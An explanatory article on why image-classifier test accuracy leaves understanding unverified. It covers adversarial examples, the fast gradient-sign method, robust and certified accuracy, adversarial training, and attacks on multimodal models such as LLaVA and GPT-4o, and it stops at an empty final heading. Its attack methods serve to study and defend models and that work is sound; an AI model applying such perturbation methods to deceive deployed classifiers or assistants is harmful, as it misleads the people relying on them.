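# Test accuracy as a proxy for understanding: what a benchmark score leaves unverified

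## What a test score measures and what it leaves open

Test accuracy is the share of examples that a machine-learning model labels correctly on data kept out of its training. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Research papers on image classifiers usually report test accuracy first, and leaderboards usually rank models by it. The scores are high; on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best published model labels 99.50% of the test pictures correctly, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026).

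A classifier with a high test score can still mislabel a picture it has just labelled correctly if someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. In *Why Do Our Models Learn?*, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry (2020) showed an audience a photograph of a pig that a leading classifier recognised with high confidence. He then added a faint, specially computed layer of noise. The photograph looked the same, but the classifier labelled it an airliner with even higher confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already described the effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) produced it in GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier of the time, with a change about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

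Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". Whether this follows depends on what the test measured.

### How a test set works

Developers train an image classifier on pictures that people have labelled, called the training data, rather than giving it a written description of each object. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A large model could achieve this by memorising every picture, so developers hold some labelled pictures back as a test set and run the finished model on those. A high score on the test set rules out memorising as the whole explanation, because whatever patterns the model learned also predict the labels of pictures that were not in the training data.

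The reasoning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples, as if someone had shuffled one pile of pictures and split it in two.

Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frog and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton) describes a test set of 1,000 randomly selected pictures from each class. ImageNet is far larger. The version made for its annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has 1,000 classes and over a million training images. Researchers mostly test on its 50,000 "validation" images because the labels of the official test set are not public (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer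 Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

MNIST's makers partly created the common source of its training and test sets. The digits came from two collections by NIST, the US standards agency, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. But the employees wrote much more cleanly, so LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two collections, as they explain in *The MNIST Database*. Each group supplies half of each set, and no writer appears in both sets. The mixing makes the test a fairer one for learning methods, but it also removes the change from tidy to untidy writers that a digit reader in a post office would meet.

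When training and test pictures share a source, a classifier can also score well by using cues unrelated to what it is supposed to recognise. In a thought experiment of Madry's, a classifier is trained on pictures of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is orange for every dog and blue for every cat. The classifier will rely on the pixel because it predicts the label perfectly. If the test pictures have the same coloured pixels, a program that has learned nothing about animals scores 100%. Real datasets contain weaker cues of this kind. According to Madry, bow ties appear more often on cats than on dogs in ImageNet, so adding a bow tie to a picture makes a classifier more likely to label it a cat, and relying on bow ties improves its score on the test set.

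### The score as an average

Written out, test accuracy is a plain average. Each of the n test pictures counts 1 if the model's label f(x) matches the recorded label y, and 0 if it does not:

test accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The test set is a sample, so another sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the usual estimate of this variation. A score p on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. A model with 95% accuracy on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 0.43 points either way. On 500 pictures, the same score would have a margin of 1.9 points.

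The formula is unreliable for very small test sets. If a model answers all 50 questions of a test correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and describes an exact alternative, the Clopper-Pearson interval. For 50 correct answers out of 50, this interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

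Wrong labels are a bigger problem than sampling error for the large image datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged picture to five online workers, counting the label as an error when fewer than three of them agreed with it. They found errors in 0.15% of the MNIST test set, 0.54% of CIFAR-10's and 5.83% of the ImageNet validation images. Adding more pictures of the same kind would shrink the 0.43-point sampling error but not the share of wrong labels. Label errors matter most near the top of the table. The best CIFAR-10 model gets 50 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, and Northcutt and colleagues found 54 wrong labels in the same set.

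They also found that larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse than them on the same pictures once people had corrected the labels. The overall rankings of models held up after the corrections, so the label errors are no reason to discard the benchmarks. But the score measures agreement with the recorded label, even where that label is wrong.

### Robust accuracy

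The 0.43-point error bar covers other pictures from the same source, where a photograph with computed noise in it would practically never turn up. None of these error bars applies to the altered pig, so the same model can score 95% and still fail on that image.

Robust accuracy is the standard way of bringing such cases into the count. It starts from a set of allowed perturbations, changes to the input that should leave the right answer as it was. For CIFAR-10 the usual set lets every colour value in the picture move up or down by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A picture now counts as correct only if the model labels the original and every allowed alteration of it correctly. In the notation above, with Δ for the set of perturbations and δ for any one of them:

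robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

It is still an average over test pictures, but an average of worst results.

Test accuracy can never be lower than robust accuracy. The set Δ of allowed changes includes a change of size zero, which leaves the picture as it was, so a model that fails on the original picture also fails the stricter test. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states the same relation for errors. Robust error is at least as large as ordinary error, and the two are equal when the allowed change is zero.

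Test accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can be as low as zero even when test accuracy is high. Suppose a model labels 99 of 100 test pictures correctly, but each of those 99 has a single allowed alteration that flips the label. Test accuracy is 99% and robust accuracy is 0%. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the test set contains only one version of each picture. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 settings within the allowance, which makes as many as 10^3,780 possible versions.

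Real models come close to this extreme. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The effect also appears in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of the altered ones. Each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a large allowance, but people can still read the altered digits easily.

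Robust accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can check all 10^3,780 versions of a picture. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead use algorithms to search for a perturbation that causes an error, and count a picture as robust if the search finds none. A better search might have found one, so published figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The exception is a measured 0%, which is exact because the search found an error for every picture.

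### A working definition of understanding

High robust accuracy would still fall short of what most people mean by understanding a concept. A workable definition is that a classifier has a robust understanding of a concept to the extent that its answers change when the concept's defining details change, but not when irrelevant details do.

Stability means that a shopper checking whether milk is past its date reaches the same answer when the dairy switches from a blue carton to a red one. Sensitivity means that the answer changes when a new printed date requires it, even if only one digit is different. The red carton is a much bigger visual change than the digit, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it should affect the answer.

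Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They call a change a "nuisance" if a human judge would keep the label and "semantic" if the judge would alter it, and they found that networks mishandle both kinds. The pig example is a failure of stability under a nuisance change. To show the opposite failure, they built images with the visible content of other classes, and a competitive ImageNet network gave these images exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 classes as it gave the original.

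Robust accuracy measures whether a model keeps its answer when an input changes slightly, but not whether it changes its answer when the correct label changes. Training for the first can make the second worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Models trained to ignore small changes still labelled it a 3. The paper also examines an MNIST model with a mathematical guarantee that it would label 87% of test digits correctly even if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 of the pixel range. Some changes within that limit turn one digit into another. On digits that the researchers had altered by hand to do this, the model agreed with human readers 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The robust accuracy formula counts keeping the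 original label on such digits as a success.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Finding a better measure of which changes are small is therefore not an easy way to repair the formula. In practice, somebody has to decide which details matter for each concept, and test those.

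The definition concerns only behaviour. Two models that give the same answer to every input satisfy it equally, even if one works from outlines and the other from an enormous table of stored cases. The definition doesn't establish whether either model has anything resembling a person's grasp of "cat", which is a question about what goes on inside the model.

### Unverified is different from absent

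By this definition, a high test score leaves understanding unverified, but it does not show that understanding is absent. The network of Salvatore and colleagues has 94.78% test accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% and 75.28% under the same allowance. The more robust model's test accuracy is about one point lower, but its robust accuracy is about 75 points higher. Someone who saw only the test scores could not tell which model was robust.

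*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reached a similar result by deliberately training sets of models that performed alike on data from the familiar source but behaved differently elsewhere. It also warns that a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later. This caution applies to harder tests as well, and to the 75.28% model, which fails on about a quarter of the pictures under changes that should not matter. That model's robust accuracy is also no evidence about its sensitivity.

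A model that scores 95% on CIFAR-10, where guessing yields 10%, has found patterns that predict the labels in that source. A low score on correctly labelled pictures would be evidence against understanding, since a model that met the definition should classify ordinary pictures correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved from "unverified" to "not learning the true underlying concepts" because of the altered pictures. Those pictures refute the claim that the classifiers' answers are stable under changes nobody can see, but they do not show that the classifiers had learned nothing of the concept. A model can meet each half of the definition to a greater or lesser degree, and measuring that degree requires inputs that the test set does not contain.

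## Searching for errors next to correctly classified images

The altered pictures that Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013 came from a deliberate search. They began with an assumption that most people in the field shared: a classifier that labels a photograph correctly should give the same label to every photograph that differs from it imperceptibly, because a change that small cannot turn a bus into a bird. To test this, they took a picture x that a network had labelled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

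minimise ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l and every value in x + r stays in the valid pixel range

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The problem can't be solved exactly for most neural networks, so they used an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the pixels, balancing a small change against high confidence in the wrong label.

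The search succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, with changes averaging about 0.65% of the pixel range.

Networks trained on different images can share weaknesses, so these errors are not all quirks of a single network. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They altered test digits until a network from the first half got all of them wrong, then showed the same digits to a network from the second half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, against 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from 0.06 to 0.1 of the pixel range, it got 43% wrong, against 2.7% with random noise.

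### The Potemkin village and the linear explanation

These results led Goodfellow and colleagues to their conclusion about "true underlying concepts". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, named after the fake settlements that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin put up along Catherine the Great's route. The classifiers work on naturally occurring pictures, but their flaws show up on inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally.

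They also gave 10,000 images of pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. A sensible response would be to spread the probability over all ten digits, since the images contain none. But on 98.35% of the images, the network gave a single digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. A CIFAR-10 network made similar errors on coloured noise, and in about half of them it labelled the image a frog.

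Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that the errors sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among the correctly classified pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, which needs only multiplication and addition. A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A score above some threshold means one class, and a score below it means the other. Now suppose that someone may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they increase every input that has a positive weight by ε and decrease every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes an extra ε|wᵢ|, so with m for the mean size of the weights:

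change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × m

The change allowed in each input value is the same regardless of the picture's size, but the resulting change in the score grows with the number of inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. With a mean weight magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value, the size used in the GoogLeNet demonstration, the score moves by 0.007 × 150,528 × 0.01, or about 10.5. In logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, that is enough to lower a picture's score from 5 to −5.5, which would reduce the probability of "cat", for example, from 99.3% to 0.4%.

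The same change per value would move the score of an MNIST digit, which has only 784 pixels, by about 0.05 at the same mean weight. This may be partly why experiments on digits use much larger changes than experiments on photographs.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, because their designers choose components that are easy to train and those components are mostly linear. If so, a formula for linear models should also work on networks:

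η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, which measures how far the output of a model with parameters θ is from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how quickly the loss changes as each pixel value increases, and taking the sign keeps only the direction of that change. The perturbation η moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Finding η takes one gradient calculation, while the earlier search needed many.

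The formula gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is how the classifier of 3s and 7s in the previous section went from 1.6% error to 99%. It is an approximation for deeper networks, but a stronger network that mislabelled about 1% of ordinary digits still mislabelled 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Combining twelve such networks hardly helped, as the group mislabelled 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve.

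The linear account also fits the pattern of errors better than the idea of isolated pockets does. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one picture of a 4 steadily in the direction given by the formula, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If the errors lay in isolated pockets, the label should have alternated between right and wrong. The linear account also suggests why networks share weaknesses, since models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When the stronger network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not explain every error, including some that carry over between models.

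An RBF network was less confident in its mistakes than other classifiers. It responds only to inputs close to patterns it has stored, and it got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those mistakes. But RBF networks handle ordinary variation poorly, such as a change in a digit's position, so few people would choose one for photographs.

The derivation makes the Potemkin comparison look a little too harsh. The classifier of 3s and 7s adds up hundreds of small pieces of evidence. Together they sort ordinary digits well, but someone who shifts them all at once can outweigh the strokes a person would look at. Some of those pieces may be "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

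### Why random noise does little harm

The perturbation in the formula works because the change to every pixel moves the score in the same direction. In random noise, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel.

Suppose that each of the 150,528 values moves up or down by 0.007 at random, and that every weight has size 0.01. The average effect on the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε × m × √n = 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03. The deliberate change moved the score by 10.5, which is 388 times as much, although no pixel moved any further.

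Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still labelled 51% correctly. Changes designed to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation.

A developer who adds random noise to some test pictures and sees little change in the score learns almost nothing about robust accuracy, which depends on the worst version of each picture within the allowed amount of change. Random noise can miss that version, since the model may classify nearly all the others correctly.

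### Bounding robust accuracy from above and below

Researchers call any algorithm that searches for the worst version of an image an "attack", even if nobody intends harm. Accuracy under attack is the upper bound on robust accuracy described in the previous section, and a weaker search gives a looser bound.

Researchers have repeatedly overestimated robustness because their searches missed errors. Some defences leave the errors in place but make the gradient useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found that robust accuracy was lower than earlier tests had shown in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*). A 2025 re-evaluation of defences that "clean" each picture with an image generator before classifying it found that their robustness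 collapsed once the attack calculated the gradients correctly.

AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The leaderboard's maintainers also invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular model, and they report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for that model.

A certificate works in the opposite direction. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given picture can alter the model's label. The share of test pictures that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound, because some of the uncertified pictures may be safe too:

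certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If attacks break 25 of 100 pictures and certificates cover 40, robust accuracy lies somewhere between 40% and 75%.

In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. If the product of these factors is small enough, no small change to the picture can alter the label. The factors for AlexNet's eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. But a large product does not prove that errors exist, because the layers may never all reach their worst case on the same input.

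Later methods give tighter guarantees. Formal verification calculates the range of values that the allowed pictures could produce at each layer, and checks that no wrong label can score highest. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify some safe pictures. The guarantee for 87% of MNIST test digits in the previous section is a certified figure.

Randomised smoothing instead changes the classifier so that it labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If a share p of the copies receives that label, and p is more than half, then no change to the picture of overall size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed size is 0.64. In practice, the method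 estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

That guarantee does not cover much of what the usual test allows. The test lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by 8 steps out of 255, a change of overall size 1.74, but the certificate covers only changes up to 0.64. The software can also be wrong. Talluri notes that one project found bugs in three established verification programs.

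### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which puts the search inside the training process. At each step, the training program takes a batch of labelled pictures, looks for allowed changes that raise the model's loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the changed pictures. The changes have to be recomputed constantly, because the model's weak spots move as it learns. Madry's group gave the method its standard form, which nests one optimisation inside another:

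minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The objective is the training counterpart of the robust accuracy formula, with the loss in place of a right-or-wrong score.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training that weighted ordinary and altered digits equally. It cut their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected from the cancelling argument. Adversarial training also slightly reduced error on the ordinary test, from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the network misclassified an altered digit, though, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

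The 17.9% figure makes the model look more robust than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) note in *MeanSparse* that resistance gained this way does not carry over well to more complex attacks, and that training against attacks with many small steps works better but takes more computation. One-step training can also fail abruptly partway through. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs on a small CIFAR-10 network collapsed, and their robust accuracy averaged 50.45%.

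That is well short of the record, which Amini and colleagues set in 2024. They took the most robust CIFAR-10 network available, already adversarially trained, and modified it to replace any internal value close to its average over the training data with that average. This removes small fluctuations that carry little information about the image but that an attack can exploit. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining.

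In July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue with ordinary ones and found this model still at the top. The newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024. The table gives his figures for the most robust model on each of three test sets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test set | Allowed change per colour value | Test accuracy, most robust model | Robust accuracy, same model | Test accuracy, best ordinary model |
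|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

For about 1,830 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the most robust model classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some almost identical version. This is much better than ordinary networks, which can fail on every image, but it is still poor, because people would find the altered images no harder to classify.

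The robust models also score lower on the ordinary test. Part of the 5.9-point gap on CIFAR-10 arises because the best ordinary model has a different design, so Bunzel also compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of exactly the same design. The robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate. Some loss of this kind is provably unavoidable in certain artificial problems. A developer who chose models by test accuracy alone would reject every robust model in the catalogue. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a November 2026 study of robust ImageNet classifiers, adds that robustness does not guarantee that a model sees as people do.

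### Current multimodal models

Multimodal models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take a picture and a question as input and reply in words. They are far more capable than the classifiers of 2013, and random noise barely affects them. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten hosted models questions about computer-generated scenes, then repeated the questions with random noise added to the pictures. At the heaviest noise level, Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1 percentage points, the most of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1.

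This is welcome, but random grain is the easy case, for the reasons given above. Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B with multiple-choice questions on about 3,500 pictures, then moved each picture sideways by a few pixels in several ways. Accuracy went from 61.7% to 61.4%, but 694 answers changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. For 16.8% of the pictures, at least one of the shifts changed the answer.

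Larger models scored higher, but their answers were no more consistent when the pictures were changed. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was right 53% of the time, against 47% for the 4-billion version. Yet the share of pictures with at least one changed answer was also higher, at 67% for the larger model and 47% for the smaller. These two shares cover a wider range of changes, including rotation and text laid over the picture, so they are not comparable with the 16.8%.

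Hosted models have shown the same weakness, at least in older versions. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that shifts of up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer on 19% of pictures for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, an open model answered yes when asked whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies, then no after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left. They also found that stable answers were much more likely to be correct, so instability is a useful warning sign even when the right answer is unknown.

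Changes found by deliberate search remain the hardest test. Wani and colleagues report that these succeeded more than 79% of the time within the usual allowance of 8 steps out of 255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that such changes reduced an undefended model's performance to near zero. Their base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is several years old. Adversarial training of the whole system helped if the part that processes images was already robust, but otherwise made the system worse on both ordinary and altered pictures.

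All of these searches used open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. The gradient is harder to obtain for a hosted model, so the 2026 hosted models' good results under random grain are not evidence of how they would perform in the worst case.

### Whether imperceptible changes matter

Researchers present much of this work as security research, but Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that it rarely describes a plausible attacker. In the standard test, the attacker gets a random image from the test set and can make only changes too small to notice. Real attackers usually choose their own starting image and have no need to keep their changes so small.

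Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the attacker can make large, obvious changes. In practice, people crop the video or film a television screen, and a defence against invisible noise would not stop them. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for cases in which an attacker must avoid suspicion, such as a voice assistant that obeys a command hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement. Even there, they had to assume that the device would not announce what it was doing.

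This argument is persuasive about security, and a developer worried about fraud should not take much comfort from 75.28%. It is a weaker objection to using small changes as a diagnostic. Whether anyone would attack a classifier hardly matters when the aim is to test whether its answers depend on the details that define a concept. Invisible changes are convenient for this test because nobody can dispute the right answer. A picture that looks exactly like a pig should still get the label "pig". Gilmer and colleagues did not rule out this use, since they confined their criticism to work motivated by security. They also observed that the failures of learned models will not necessarily be obvious from error on held-out data.

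A diagnostic can still be too narrow. Talluri describes an evaluation of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When only the most damaging attack counted, the models did worse than random guessing. A model trained to resist one kind of irrelevant change may have little resistance to others.

The diagnostic also doesn't estimate how often errors occur in normal use, where computed noise almost never appears. But a camera that moves slightly between two shots can shift the picture by a few pixels without any attacker, and shifts that small changed some of GPT-4o's answers.

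## Training experiments on which features accuracy rewards

Searching a finished classifier for errors can find them, but experiments that alter the training data come closer to explaining why training produced a classifier that makes them. If a network trained on altered pictures still does well on ordinary test pictures, the patterns that the alteration left in place must be useful on ordinary pictures too.

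Most of these experiments relate to shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't part of what the label means, like the coloured pixel and the bow ties in Madry's examples. Nothing in a training algorithm that only reduces errors on labelled examples favours a cat's ears over its bow tie. Other shortcuts include hospital-specific marks on X-rays and words in text questions that give away the answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some highly predictive cues are invisible to people, and that adversarial perturbations work by reversing them.

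### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. They consider two classes, for example dogs with y = +1 and cats with y = −1, and scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

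average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average when each picture undergoes whichever allowed perturbation hurts the feature most:

average of [ min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature agrees with the label on ordinary pictures but disagrees with it in the worst case:

average of y × f(x) > 0, but average of [ min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ) ] < 0

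Suppose furriness has a usefulness of 0.8, a faint pixel pattern has a usefulness of 0.3, and an allowed perturbation can lower either value by 0.5. In the worst case, furriness drops to 0.3 and still points to the right class, while the pixel pattern drops to −0.2 and points to the wrong one.

Ordinary training depends only on the first formula. In the simplest version of the model, the classifier adds up weighted features, and its loss falls as the total agrees better with the labels. A visible feature and an invisible one therefore reduce the loss equally if they are equally useful.

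### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether invisible features are useful on their own by building a training set in which only those features were a reliable guide to the right answer. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Then they chose a target class for each training picture, such as frog for a picture of a dog, and searched for a small change that made the network give the picture that label. They stored the changed picture with the target label. The overall size of the change was at most 0.5, less than a third of what the usual limit of 8 steps per colour value allows, so the dog still looked like a dog.

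A person looking at the finished set would see dogs labelled as frogs and ships as trucks. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on this set, then tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

They made one version by drawing each target class at random and another by shifting every class to the next on the list, so that all dogs were labeled frogs and all frogs were labeled horses. They also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad kinds of animal.

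| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the network learned a good deal about real dogs and frogs from both altered sets. The 43.7% result is the most informative, although it is the lowest, because the random-label result has a second possible explanation. When labels are random, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label. Nudging a picture towards "frog" can add a faint trace of a robust frog feature, and a network can learn from that trace because nothing else in the set contradicts it.

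In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear model on only ten features, taken from a simple classifier, that provably stay useful under small changes. Trained on the random-label set, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so robust features account for some of the 63.3%, possibly more than his simple model could detect. It reached 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the shifted-label set.

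The shifted set rules this out because its robust features consistently indicate the wrong answer. Every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, so a network that learned from the visible animals would label an ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero. Instead, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network to compute the changes. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so its perturbations should contain few of them. A new network trained on the resulting pictures gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, as expected if it had learned from the visible animals.

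Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) points out that the definition of a "useful and non-robust" feature also covers a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one. In the shifted set, though, a perturbation would reverse only the useless part of such a mixture, and the useful part would teach the network the wrong label. Reaching 43.7% therefore requires features that are both predictive and fragile.

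These features also help explain why separately trained networks share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label set built with one ordinary network. The designs that learned most from the set were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five sets of small medical images. The resulting network scored 59.24% on a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia set, where guessing gives 50%. Because the labels were random, some of this accuracy may come from leakage of the kind Goh found.

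Mouton and colleagues' second comparison avoids that problem. On the tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When they degraded the test images with noise, blurring and other artificial corruptions, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. The order reversed in this way on four of the five sets.

### The robustified dataset

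In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, whose values the final step combines to produce a label. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values in that layer as the original. They gave the new picture the original's label. The new picture should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything else from the random starting picture should be unrelated to the label.

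They then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures without attacks. As a control, they built a second set by the same method from an ordinary network's internal values. The table gives robust accuracy for two limits on the overall size of the change.

| Training set and method | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, size 0.25 | Robust accuracy, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
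| Robustified data, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control data, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Normal data, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller perturbation size, so fragility cannot come entirely from the network's design or the training algorithm. But training on the robustified data gave much lower robust accuracy than adversarial training, especially at the larger size.

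### Adversarial examples without useful features

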